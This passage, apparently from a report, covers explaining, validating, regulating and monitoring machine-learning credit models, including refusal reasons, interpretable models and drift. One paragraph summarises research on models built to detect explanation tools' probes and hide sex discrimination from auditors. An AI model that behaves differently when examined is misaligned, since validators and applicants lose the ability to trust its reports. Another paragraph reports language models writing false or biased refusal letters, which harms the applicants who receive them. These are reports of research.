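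Changing the reference applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants, though the model and their records stayed the same. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults changed the leading reason for only about 7%. A lender would therefore be wrong to work hard on its model's accuracy but choose its reference applicants carelessly.

One refused applicant was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000 and had an account more than 90 days late. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the shift was unusually large.

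| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit use of the references | 53% | 27% |
| References with an account at least 30 days late | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution to late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Attribution to card and credit-line debt | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Attribution to age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap, including three smaller factors | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random references used just as much of their credit as the applicant, so the applicant's late payments stand out. The similar references had all paid late themselves, so the comparison with them makes the debt stand out instead. Against the random group, the second-largest adverse factor would be the age of the credit file, although the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. This is not an error, because the simulation contains a rule that makes new files less risky when credit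 use is high, and the trees learned it. But few applicants given "length of credit history" as a reason would guess that their history was too long.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval cutoff, because a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant rather than approved them. Their argument rules out comparison with an ideal customer, but it doesn't settle which of these two groups to use, since both sit just above the cutoff. A lender could choose the group after seeing which reason was less awkward to give. Setting the rule for choosing a group before refusing anyone would prevent that.

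### Tests that disagree

Lenders can test a reason by changing the applicant's record and scoring it again. FinRegLab outlines a procedure in which the lender replaces the values behind a reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, then checks that the score improves and the reason drops down the list. This catches reasons that had no effect on the score. In the four-factor example, late payments and recent applications would both pass, and the lender would discover the two factors that affected the score more only if it also tested factors the notice left out.

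Researchers have proposed many other tests of faithfulness, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One, called comprehensiveness, measures how far the prediction falls when the tester removes the named factors. Another, called sufficiency, measures how much of the prediction survives when the tester keeps only those factors. The four-factor example is enough to make them conflict:

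| Notice | Fall in log-odds when both named factors go | Log-odds above the reference when only they remain |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments and high credit use | 7 | 3 |

The second notice does better on the comprehensiveness test, and the first does better on the sufficiency test. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight such tests in a common form and concluded that they differ because an explanation can make several claims about a model, such as that the decision depended on certain factors or that those factors were enough to produce it. A vendor's assurance that its explanations are faithful therefore means little unless the vendor also names the test and the reference applicant.

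### Reasons from unnamed numbers

Unlike the inputs discussed so far, the numbers that a transaction model produces have no names. If a lender feeds a list of them into boosted trees, a Shapley calculation might attribute a third of the gap to number 117, which the lender could not give as a reason on a notice. The lender could treat the whole list as one factor and report "your transaction history", but that phrase would cover anything from a missed repayment to a change of supermarket. FinRegLab warns that examiners may well find that a reason breaks the rules if it is too vague for applicants to tell whether the lender made a mistake.

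Models that combine named and learned features, which did best in several of the studies described earlier, can split one reason for a refusal between the two kinds of feature. Suppose late payments raise the log-odds by 3, half through a named count of late payments and half through the learned features. The named count then gets an attribution of only 1.5 and ranks below recent applications at 2.5. Unless the lender can trace the other half through the network, the notice will understate the most important reason.

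The lender therefore has to trace the score to individual transactions. An exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. Six groups of inputs require 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, since each group can take either person's values. The 146 transactions that fit into Nubank's model on average would require about 10⁴⁴ runs (2¹⁴⁶). A lender can instead estimate each transaction's contribution from a sample of the orders in which the values can be swapped, but then has to show that the leading reasons don't depend on the sample.

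FinRegLab reports that lenders with neural networks tend to use another method, Integrated Gradients. It moves the inputs from the reference to the applicant in small steps and adds up the effect of each input along the way. Intermediate values make sense for an income or a balance, but not for a category such as the day of the week. In a transaction model, the steps would therefore have to run through the numbers that represent each token inside the network, and most points along the way would not correspond to any transaction.

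It is also unclear what the lender should swap. The lender can replace the applicant's average spending with another person's, but the applicant's fortieth transaction has no corresponding transaction in a reference history that may be twice as long.

Deleting transactions avoids the search for a counterpart but creates histories that no customer could have. If the lender deletes the payday loan of 300 from the March account described earlier, the repayment still leaves the account in April. If it deletes the salary, the customer seems to pay rent with no income. Sudjianto and Burakov face a simpler version of this problem with card debt, where credit use is the balance divided by the limit. They replace all three figures together, because changing one alone would produce an impossible record. A transaction history contains many more such links, and nobody has a complete list of them. The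 network has never seen the altered histories in training, so its output may jump only because the history is strange, not because the deleted transaction mattered.

Deletion also leaves a gap in the model's input. If the lender fills the gap with older transactions, it changes two things at once. If it doesn't, the customer looks less active than they were.

A different design could make part of the tracing exact. *TRACK* (2026) describes a network for detecting money laundering in which each number in an account's list comes from one identifiable transaction. Suppose a credit model with this design produces the list 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and its final formula multiplies these by 1, 2 and −1. If a payday loan supplied the first two numbers and a rent payment the third, the loan contributes 1.8 to the score and the rent −0.2. The score is the sum of these contributions and a fixed constant.

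This method gives only a partial answer. A list of 64 numbers can be traced to at most 64 transactions, so all the others get exactly zero, even if they resemble the ones that counted. *TRACK* therefore uses a separate score to rank all of an account's transactions for investigators, and treats the two results as answers to different questions. The tracing method also would not transfer to Nubank's design, where every number in the list can depend on the whole transaction history. No published study seems to have tested the reasons given to applicants when a credit model uses transactions, so the case for each possible fix rests mainly on work with named features.

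### Grouping transactions by type

The most obvious fix is to group transactions into categories such as short-term loans, gambling or income. Lenders already do something similar with named features. FinRegLab gives the example of a refused applicant whose four largest attributions all concern late card payments over different periods. Listed separately, these would fill the notice. Grouped together, they form one reason with a total attribution of 0.7, which leaves room for high credit use (0.2), unsecured debt (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). The online lender Upstart describes the same approach in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It adds up the attributions of similar features and ranks the totals.

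Sudjianto and Burakov point out that adding up the Shapley values of a group's inputs generally gives a different result from treating the group as a single input from the start, although FinRegLab treats the addition as valid. The difference can be large with transactions. Suppose a model raises the log-odds by 1 only when a history contains nine particular payday loans and a returned direct debit. If the lender treats each transaction as a separate input, each of the ten events receives 0.1, so the payday loans total 0.9 and the returned direct debit receives 0.1. If the lender groups the transactions by type first, each of the two groups receives 0.5.

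Both answers divide the gap correctly, but the first gives payday loans a larger share only because there are nine of them. Grouping first seems the better choice for a notice, since the applicant will read about categories rather than single transactions. It is also feasible to compute, because twelve categories need 4,096 runs of the model per reference applicant. The result still depends on the category boundaries. If the lender's rules classify a furniture shop as gambling, the notice will be wrong even though the score never used those rules.

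Categories also leave out order and timing. A network might lower an applicant's score because they took a payday loan just after their salary stopped, and the notice would list "short-term loans" and "income" without mentioning the sequence. This might be lawful, since Regulation B does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted, but it would help the applicant less than a notice that described the sequence.

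The stated reason also needs to give the right direction. Some models learn that very low credit use is risky as well as very high use, so a standard phrase such as "credit use too high" would be false for some applicants. Upstart says it analyses direction for this reason. Direction is harder to check for a category of transactions such as "income", which could count against someone because it is low, irregular or recently interrupted.

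### Features that learn but keep their names

Another option is to let a network learn how to summarise a history but restrict the form of the summary, so that each result has a meaning. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* uses two running figures. In their simplest form they are

eₜ = α eₜ₋₁ + xₜ

mₜ = the larger of mₜ₋₁ and xₜ

where x is a monthly amount such as a card balance. The first figure is recent exposure, in which older months fade at a rate α that the network can learn. The second is the worst month so far.

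The two customers from earlier, with balances of 0, 400, 800, 400 and 800, 400, 0, 400, had identical summary statistics. If α is 0.5, recent exposure ends at 900 for the first and 600 for the second, while the worst month is 800 for both. The lender could refuse the first customer for "high recent card balances", and that reason would be accurate. The design also guarantees that a higher balance never lowers the predicted risk, so the high balances can't have counted in the customer's favor.

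Because of this restriction, the figures can't capture several bad months in a row, an event at a particular point in the history, or the lowest balance. They added nothing when the credit model could already use a large, unrestricted set of hand-built features. They helped most when the lender allowed only summaries it could audit, but even then they recovered only about 5% of the accuracy lost to this rule. The tests measured predictions, not refusal notices. They also used monthly or similar summaries, so they can't show how much of the benefit of raw card payments would remain.

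Sudjianto and Burakov cite a September 2026 working manuscript by Sudjianto that directly addresses refusal notices. According to its title, it covers neural credit models with monthly histories, interpretable temporal features and exact checks on attributions. The manuscript does not appear to be publicly available, so outside readers cannot yet judge how well the approach works.

### Showing what would have changed the decision

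A lender can also look for a counterfactual, the smallest change to the record that would have led to approval. This works well in the four-factor example. If the applicant was 3.5 log-odds units above the cutoff, correcting the credit use figure would have secured the loan, but correcting the late payments would not have. The method also fits the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, in which the court accepted that a company might explain a decision by describing how different data would have affected it.

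Nair and colleagues list some difficulties that arise even with named features. The cutoff is itself an estimate, each applicant gets a different comparison, and people can change some things more easily than others. Finding the smallest change also requires a common scale for comparing, say, 1,000 less debt with one fewer late payment.

With a transaction model, the approved list of numbers nearest to the applicant's may not match any possible history, so the lender would have to search among real or realistic histories. The result may still be of little practical use, because a customer can't undo a past payday loan. They can only avoid taking another and wait for the old one to drop out of the model's input. That could take about a month for a frequent card user at Nubank, and much longer for a customer with few transactions.

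A counterfactual also cannot replace the principal reasons in an American notice. The smallest change that would have led to approval might involve only credit use, even if a bankruptcy contributed more to the refusal, and the lender would still have to name the bankruptcy. A counterfactual makes more sense as an addition to the principal reasons, especially where a small error in the record could have decided the outcome.

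### Putting the reasons into words

Some developers now use language models to turn attributions into readable letters. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five such models on four data sets, including German loan applications from the 1970s. They gave each model the applicant's details, typical values among accepted applicants and the three features with the largest attributions. They then checked the model's text against those facts.

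The language models' explanations sometimes contained plausible but false statements. Certain feature values triggered these errors, and those values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. When the researchers also gave the models characteristics such as sex or age, the models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding the characteristics removed most of the other differences.

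All the underlying predictions came from random forests, another kind of tree model, with named features. A language model asked to explain an attribution to feature number 117 would have no named fact to work from, so a fluent sentence about the applicant's spending would be a guess. Even if the feature were a named category, such as short-term loans, the lender would need to check the wording against the applicant's transactions before sending the letter.

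## Whether lenders and regulators can check the model

A notice can give an applicant the true reason for a refusal even when the model is bad. If a scorecard took 40 points off everyone who shops on Sundays, the notice could truthfully name Sunday shopping as the reason, but the rule would still be senseless. Explaining one decision is therefore different from validation, which means checking whether the whole model is fit for its purpose and for the people it will score. Someone other than the model's developer usually carries out the validation.

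### What a validator does with a scorecard

The validator first checks whether each line moves the score in the right direction. In the three-line scorecard shown earlier, applicants with more late payments lose more points, as they should. But on the income line, an applicant who earns 2,000 a month loses 3 points for reporting it and would gain 2 by leaving the question blank. That 5-point difference raises the estimated odds of repayment by about 19% (2 to the power 5/20). People who left the question blank may have repaid well in the past, so an accuracy test would not reveal the problem. But applicants who learn of the pattern can exploit it by not reporting their income.

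The validator then asks where each input comes from, whether the lender had it on the decision date, and why it should be related to repayment. The validator also refits the scorecard on other samples to see whether the points stay about the same. If two late payments lower the score by 29 points in one sample and 5 in another, those points are probably based on too few cases. Finally, the validator records the limits on the score's use, for example that the lender built it for credit cards and has not tested it on mortgages.

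Some of this work carries over to learned features unchanged, and some needs a substitute.

| Check | Scorecard | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on later records | Compare predicted and actual defaults | The same |
| Limits of use | List the products and customers tested | The same, and also list the records that trained the network |
| Direction | Read the points | Change raw records and score them again |
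| Plausibility | Question each named input | Question each source of records, and retrain without it |
| Stability | Refit and compare the points | Retrain and compare customers' scores |

A validator can't tell the direction of a learned feature's effect from the sign of its weight, even when the final formula is as simple as a scorecard's. Suppose a network returns two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the score is 3z₁ − z₂. A customer with the values (2, 1) scores 5. Another network might return the sum and difference, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, which are (3, 1) for this customer. The formula (z₁ + z₂) + 2(z₁ − z₂) then gives every customer the same score as before. The two models make identical decisions, but the second weight is negative in one and positive in the other. For the same reason, a validator can't learn anything from how much a weight changes when the lender retrains the network.

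Comparing scores avoids this problem. If two training runs each refuse 100 of 1,000 applicants and only 80 people are on both lists, then 20 of the refusals in each run depend on chance differences in training, and the two runs could still have the same AUC.

To check that a missed payment never lowers predicted risk, the validator can add one to real histories and look for cases where the risk falls. If 3,000 randomly chosen histories produce no such case, the standard upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.1% with 95% confidence (3 divided by 3,000). At a lender with 100 million customers, up to about 100,000 people could still have scores that would improve after a missed payment. The test also covers only the kind of missed payment that the validator added, whereas reading one line of a scorecard shows the direction of the effect for every customer.

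### The case for requiring interpretable models

An interpretable model is one that a person can follow from the inputs to the score. In the best-known case for such models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. Applied to lending, the argument assumes that people find errors by reading the model, that explanations added to a black box afterwards can mislead, and that interpretable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes.

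The income line supports the first premise because a minute's reading revealed a flaw that no accuracy test would have found. In *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation*, a position paper from the bank Capital One, Chen (2018) adds that explanations help lenders find faults in their data, and cites an estimate that 5% of Americans have credit report errors that harm their standing. But a reader could still have missed the leak at Nubank, which was in the dates of revised records, because a scorecard built on those records could have looked sensible.

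People also miss errors in models whose workings they can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate apartment prices. Those who saw its inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This counts against assuming that someone will notice a flaw because it is visible. But the participants were ordinary people judging single predictions, so the result doesn't tell us much about a trained validator with several weeks to spend.

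Rudin's argument for the second premise is partly logical. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and the lender could use it directly. A simple model that imitates the black box and agrees with it on 90% of applicants describes it wrongly for the other 10%. This objection is weaker against Shapley attributions, because they divide the model's actual output. Their weakness is more the choice of comparison than a failure to match the model.

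A model's builder can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with two popular tools that explain a model by altering a record and observing the output. Altered records tend to look different from real ones, so a model can be built to detect them. On a German credit data set, such a model discriminated by sex among real applicants but switched to a harmless input whenever it detected an altered record. The tools could then report the harmless input as the main factor. A validator who trains the model from the lender's own code would probably discover this, but one who can only send queries to a vendor's model might not.

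*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, reports the most relevant test of models that were not built to mislead. The researchers used tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source tools, to explain models that predicted default from credit bureau records. In one test, they changed the features a tool had identified and checked whether the predicted risk changed. Some tools reliably found features that mattered to the model, but none was best on every test, and the results also depended on how people used the tool. The second premise is therefore a fair warning but too strong as a general claim. All the features had names, however, so the result may not apply to a thousand unnamed numbers computed from a bank statement.

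The third premise has good support on tables of named features. Rudin points to a public challenge that FICO set in 2018, with about 10,000 home-equity borrowers and 23 named inputs, where an interpretable model did about as well as black boxes. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger gap on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by more than a fifth, from 26.6% to 20.8%. A better interpretable model than plain logistic regression might have closed part of that gap, so the gap is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model on that data set.

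Rudin's claim applies to data with meaningful features, which raw transactions lack. Leaving out learned features reduced performance slightly at Nubank and substantially in the credit-abuse study. A lender therefore can't assume that an interpretable model will perform nearly as well as one with learned features. It would have to build the best interpretable model it could and compare the two.

### Checking for the harm instead of reading the model

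Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) reach a different conclusion in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their theoretical model, the lender's goals differ slightly from the regulator's, and the regulator can learn only a limited amount about the lender's algorithm. The regulator can either ban algorithms too complex to disclose in full, or allow them and choose which facts about them to demand.

Banning complex models is wasteful if the conflict of interest between the lender and the regulator is limited and complex models predict sufficiently better. The regulator's choice of which facts to demand about a model matters just as much. A standard explanation tool shows what drives the score on average, such as late payments, which may be unrelated to the conflict. If the regulator worries that the lender refuses too many good borrowers in one group, it should demand facts about those refusals. In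 an application to consumer lending, complex models under this targeted oversight served both the lender and the regulator better than fully transparent models did.

This approach suits learned features in one respect, because a regulator can count wrongful refusals without knowing what any input means. But the regulator has to name the harm in advance, and no regulator would have thought to measure the blank income box. The approach also depends on outcomes that arrive late, or never for people the lender refuses.

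I would therefore apply the two positions to different lenders. A lender with a few dozen named inputs loses little by using a model that people can read, and should have to justify using any other kind. A lender that gains substantially from raw records has a case for using them, provided it measures the specific harms and publishes enough for outsiders to check.

### Designs that try to keep both

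An additive model replaces each line of a scorecard with a curve:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

A validator can plot the curve for each input and would see if the score rose with the number of late payments. The curves also capture bends that a straight line misses, and a developer can add a few terms for pairs of inputs. But a validator can interpret a curve only if they understand its input, so a model fitted to 1,024 learned features would produce 1,024 curves that nobody could judge.

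A monotone network gives the narrower guarantee that raising a chosen input, such as the number of late payments, never lowers the predicted risk. This holds by design for every possible applicant, including the 100,000 whom the sampling test might miss, although the rest of the network is still opaque. With raw records, it is hard to decide what should count as "more". Two missed payments are clearly worse than one, but it isn't obvious whether a second supermarket trip should raise or lower the risk. The monotone running figures described earlier solve this by tracking only amounts with a clear direction, but they added little accuracy.

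In distillation, a developer trains a simple model to imitate the complex model's scores. If the lender then uses the simple model to make its decisions, the validator can read exactly what the lender uses, and Rudin's objection to imitations no longer applies. However, the simple model can't distinguish between customers whose inputs are identical. The two customers with balances of 0, 400, 800, 400 and 800, 400, 0, 400 had the same five summary figures. If the network puts their default risks at 12% and 6%, a simple model restricted to those figures must give both the same risk, and its best compromise is 9%.

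Such disagreements are still useful. An analyst who sees that the network separates these customers might add a new named feature to the simple model, such as the change in balance since the first month, which is +400 for the first customer and −400 for the second. Slope's network for business payments takes a related approach, passing on only estimates that a credit officer can understand. It is the most promising of these designs for raw records, but no published study shows that any of them keeps the full gain in consumer lending.

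### What American supervisors now expect

From 2011, the main American standard for validating models was a document known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

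The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps three parts of validation: judging whether the design is sound, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring the model in use. When reviewing the theory behind a model is impractical, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be used to judge its design instead. The guidance does not require an interpretable model, so a bank could defend a transaction model by comparing it with a scorecard and testing how it responds to altered records.

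The guidance is also weaker than a rule. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unlawful or unsafe practices. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences in general. Refusing a good borrower costs the bank only a small profit, so this definition gives a validator little reason to look for such cases.

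The new guidance excludes generative AI without defining it, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers transaction models. Nubank's network learns by predicting the next token, as a chatbot does, but the lender uses it to produce a probability of default. That use makes it an ordinary predictive model, which the guidance covers, although its training method might exclude it. Classifying it by use makes more sense, because the risk to the bank and the applicant comes from the score.

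*Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 12 June, based on three unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. The regulators were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. They also asked about vendors, human oversight, access to data and whether the bank could shut a system down. They were relying on existing rules and had written no new ones.

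Federal and state supervision later changed in different ways. In August, the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. In September, state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, received a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

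In November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining "super intelligence", its current term for AI. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses examiners may review, and suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure rather than its technical sophistication. But according to a footnote, the April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic (able to act on their own). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework mentions embeddings as data a bank may need to govern, and creates no enforceable standards.

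### European duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 require the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage its risks, examine the training data and document the design. The system must keep logs, allow human oversight and reach a suitable level of accuracy. Its users must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This last duty does not require a model that people can read in full, so a transaction model could comply if the provider supplied good enough tests and instructions.

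A lender has its own duty to assess a credit-scoring system, even one it buys. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the rule that anyone using AI for credit scoring must first assess how it may affect fundamental rights.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. One reason was that technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply, were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

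A private lender's system already in use on the start date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to launch before December 2027. The exemption is hard to apply to transaction models, because lenders retrain them often. Fitting the same network to newer records looks like maintenance, and adding a new source of transactions or replacing the network looks like a change of design, but many updates will fall between the two.

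### Outside vendors and shared networks

Many lenders will buy learned features instead of training their own network. A bank might send a vendor an applicant's transactions and receive 256 numbers, without seeing the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve's guidance recognises that vendors may withhold such material, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance. Peter Idziak, a lawyer quoted by Sexton, warns lenders that they can't give "The AI said so" as the explanation for a refusal.

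A bank can do some checks without the vendor's help. It can keep a fixed set of, say, 10,000 past applicants, rescore them after every update, and see whose decision changes. It can also compare the scores with later defaults. But it can't tell from these checks whether its test customers were in the vendor's training data, which would make the results look too good. It needs a contractual right to information to find that out. The EU's AI Act offers some support. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access needed, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaches.

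When one network, often called a backbone, supplies learned features for several tasks, a flaw in it can cause errors in all of them. Suppose a lender's fraud model and credit model each wrongly flag 2% of good customers. If the errors are independent, both models will wrongly flag about 4 customers in 10,000. If the errors come from the same flaw in the shared network, that number could reach 200 in 10,000, in which case every customer whose card the lender wrongly blocked would also be refused a loan.

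The real overlap should lie between these extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether models that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures fall more often on the same people. Sharing a backbone had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it to each task. The tests did not cover bank transactions, so a lender would have to measure the overlap among its own customers.

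Validating a model for one task is little evidence that it will work on another. Revolut's PRAGMA beat the older credit model but did far worse than the existing system at detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's guidance advises banks in general terms to do further analysis before extending a model to a new use, and to consider the combined risk of models that rely on the same data or methods.

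When tasks share a backbone, one thorough check of it benefits them all, but repairs and shutdowns become harder. A bank that switches off a faulty backbone loses its fraud detection and its credit score together, unless it has kept older models ready. If the fraud team corrects how the network processes rent payments, all the learned features may shift, so the credit team has to refit and retest its model before using the new version.

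## What happens when customer behaviour changes

A lender tests its model on past customers and then uses it on future ones, so the test results may stop applying if the customers change. Such changes, known as drift, come in three kinds. In the definitions below, x stands for everything the model receives about a customer.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) names three kinds of change in customer data: covariate drift, prior drift and concept drift. In covariate drift, the mix of customers changes, but customers with the same features still default at the same rate. In prior drift, the overall default rate changes, but defaulters as a group still look like earlier defaulters, and repayers like earlier repayers. In concept drift, customers with the same features default at a different rate than before.

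Suppose a model knows only whether a customer uses credit cards heavily.

| | Share of heavy users | Default rate, heavy users | Default rate, others | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 30% | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Changed inputs | 50% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Changed default rate | 33% | 33% | 9.5% | 17.4% |
| Changed relation | 30% | 20% | 25% | 23.5% |

The inputs change if the lender attracts more heavy card users, and the model is still right about each of them. The default rate might change because a jump in energy bills doubles everyone's odds of default. The model then still ranks customers correctly, but its probabilities are too low. The share of heavy users also rises slightly, because this kind of change, by definition, keeps the make-up of the defaulters the same, and there are now more of them. The relation between card use and default might change because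 of layoffs in an industry whose workers use their cards lightly, and the model then ranks heavy and light users in the wrong order.

The overall default rate rises in all three cases. A lender that watched only that figure couldn't tell whether to leave the model alone, correct its probabilities or build a new one.

### The population stability index

Lenders often watch the inputs with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature into bins and compares each bin's share of the training customers, e, with its share of recent customers, a:

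PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

| Credit use | Training share (e) | Recent share (a) | (a − e) ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 |
| 30–60% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Over 60% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.063 |

According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, so 0.063 would fall below their threshold. The index does not measure the direction of a shift. If customers had moved the other way, from 40/30/30 to 50/30/20, the PSI would also be 0.063, even though they would be using less of their credit.

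A high population stability index (PSI) does not prove that a model has got worse. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, trained boosted trees on loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, made between 2007 and 2016. The PSI for card utilisation rose from 0.0967 in 2017 to 0.3305 in 2018, well above the usual alarm level, and the PSI for interest rates rose from 0.0741 to 0.1531. But the model's AUC barely changed, from 0.7091 to 0.7109.

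PR-AUC, however, fell from 0.41 to 0.30, at least partly because the default rate had dropped from 23.1% to 15.8%. The predicted probabilities were also off by about six percentage points on average in 2018, even though Tiwari had calibrated them on earlier loans. The model's ranking of borrowers held up, but a lender that set interest rates from those probabilities would have charged many people the wrong rate.

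The index can also stay low while a model fails. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulates a model for mental health care. In the simulation, the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but none of the input monitors gave a reliable signal.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a way to find out why a model's accuracy has fallen. The lender gives more weight to past customers who resemble the new ones, then recalculates the model's past accuracy. If the result matches the model's accuracy on new customers, the change in customers explains the fall.

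Wang measures accuracy with the KS statistic, the largest gap at any score between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below it. In one simulation, a high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of customers, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5% with the same model. Reweighting the original data to match the new customer mix gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in mix accounted for the fall. In another simulation, the model had decayed and KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. The same reweighting gave 75.4%, so the change in mix did not cause the fall.

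The weights come from a second model trained to distinguish old records from new ones. In the decay simulation, this model reached an AUC of 0.644, although the two periods had identical inputs and it should have done no better than guessing. With a thousand learned features, it could find many more false differences, so a lender would need to test it on records left out of its training.

### New shops, new formats and unreadable shifts

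Suppose the payday lender in the March account changes the description of its payments from QUICKCASH LOAN to QC*LN. A hand-written rule that counts payments containing the word "loan" now misses them. The count drops, its PSI jumps, and an analyst knows which feature to inspect. A transaction model, by contrast, receives different word fragments and returns a slightly different list of numbers. PRAGMA, Revolut's model, replaces rare fragments it has never seen with a single marker for unknown text, so two unfamiliar names can look alike.

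Inflation causes a similar problem because the network sorts amounts into fixed buckets. In the earlier example, one bucket ran from 250 to 400. After 10% inflation, a payment of 380 becomes 418 and moves to the next bucket, even if the customer's wages have risen just as fast.

New payment products can also change how many days of a customer's history the network covers. If a customer goes from five payments a day to eight because they start paying for buses and coffee by phone, the history that fits into Nubank's nuFormer shrinks from about a month to 18 days. Their monthly salary and rent may then be missing from the input on some scoring dates, even though their finances haven't changed.

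A lender could calculate a population stability index (PSI) for each of 1,024 learned features, but an alarm on feature 117 would give an analyst nothing to investigate. The indexes can also miss a serious change. Suppose half of all customers have the learned features (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1). Later, half have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Each feature is still 1 for half the customers and −1 for the rest, so both indexes are zero. But if the score is the sum of the two features, it changes from 2 or −2 to 0 for everyone. An index on the final score would detect this change but not identify its cause.

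Braithwaite and colleagues describe how Nubank continuously checks every readable input field, including descriptions, amounts and timestamps, as well as totals such as daily transactions, transactions per customer and overall spending. These checks should detect a renamed lender or a surge in small payments. They can't detect a change in how transactions relate to credit risk if the transactions look the same as before. The paper gives no alarm thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how sensitive the checks are.

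### Waiting for defaults

Comparing a model's predictions with actual defaults is the surest way to check whether it still works, but it takes time. nuFormer predicts lateness six months ahead, so on 1 December the most recent customers with known outcomes are those it scored on 1 June. The bank can't yet use newer transactions to train the model to predict default. If a new version trained on this data enters service on 1 January and runs for a year, its newest examples of default will be 19 months old by the end. Revolut's credit task uses a 12-month outcome, so the wait for outcomes is twice as long.

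The first round of training needs no data on defaults, because the network only predicts tokens, so a lender could in principle repeat it with yesterday's transactions. The network would then recognise the name of a new payday lender, but the credit model would still have no evidence about whether the payday lender's customers repay.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay before outcomes are known in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months and notes that, without outcomes, a monitor can only detect changed inputs. Some software estimates accuracy in the meantime from the model's own probabilities. If 1,000 customers each have a predicted risk of 5%, the software predicts 50 defaults. If layoffs have raised the true risk to 12%, the expected number is 120, but the predictions give no sign of the extra 70. *Evidence Sufficiency Under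 Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates are typically too optimistic when the lender most needs them, which is when the relation between inputs and default changes.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, adapts the control charts that factories use to spot faulty production. The method may control false alarms better than a fixed threshold, but like a fixed threshold, it can detect only changes that show up in the inputs and scores. Lenders can also track early signs of trouble, such as a missed first payment, which appear within weeks. However, many people who miss one payment never default.

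### What Nubank and Revolut tested

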